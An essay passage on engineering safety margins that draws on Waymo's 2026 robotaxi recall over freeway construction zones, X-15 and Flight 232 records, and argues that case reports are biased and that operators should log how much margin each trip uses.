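In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis because some had driven into highway construction zones. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 such cases. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes some in which the cars drove past signs saying that the ramp was closed. WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) counts this as the company's fourth safety recall in 28 months.

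ABC13's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) attributes the problem to software that could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures. Cars had stopped during the power cut because they were waiting for confirmation, but in this case they apparently kept going because the software did not recognise the danger. Remote help and safe stops are useful only if something triggers them.

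All the recalled cars had the same flaw, but shared software also lets a company fix every car with one update. Roadworks are common, so the flaw was a gap in the system's coverage of known conditions rather than an unforeseeable event.

Neither Waymo episode began with broken hardware on the cars, so the episodes are evidence about how a learned system handles unusual surroundings, but not about whether a learned controller can keep working after a fault such as a weak motor or a stuck joint.

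### The limits of case reports

A case report can show that a machine used a margin and what made it necessary, but not how often that margin goes unused. Ingenuity's earlier flights, for example, had not fully needed its stability margin. A margin that adds weight or makes a machine slower does so on every trip, including the uneventful ones that nobody reports.

Published cases may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 100 delivery robots meet an unforeseen fault, and spare margin saves 30 of them. If their operators publish 80% of the rescues and 10% of the losses, readers will see 24 rescues and 7 losses, and the margin will seem to have saved 77% of the robots instead of 30%.

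Aviation records may have the opposite bias, because authorities investigate fatal crashes, whereas a fault that a margin absorbs may leave no public record. Pilots of the X-15 no. 3 generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, because backup components and the adaptive gain compensated. Such compensation kept the aeroplane flying, but it can also hide that a machine has lost some of its protection.

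Even a careful count is hard to interpret unless it covers both failures and successes. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals gives no success rate without the number of cars that stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that regulators asked about the stalled cars in January, but Waymo did not give them a number. Similarly, 13 entries into work zones could be a high or low rate, depending on how many zones the cars handled correctly.

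The NTSB had the same problem after Flight 232. No central organisation collected worldwide records of engine bursts, and the FAA's annual statistics included only US operators. The board therefore recommended a worldwide database that designers and regulators could use to compare engines.

Operators could learn more by recording how much margin each trip uses, whether or not anything goes wrong. A drone operator could record the greatest tilt, peak power and longest sensor delay, and the operator of a robotaxi fleet could record the number of requests waiting for an answer. These records would show how much of each margin ordinary operation needs and reveal near misses.
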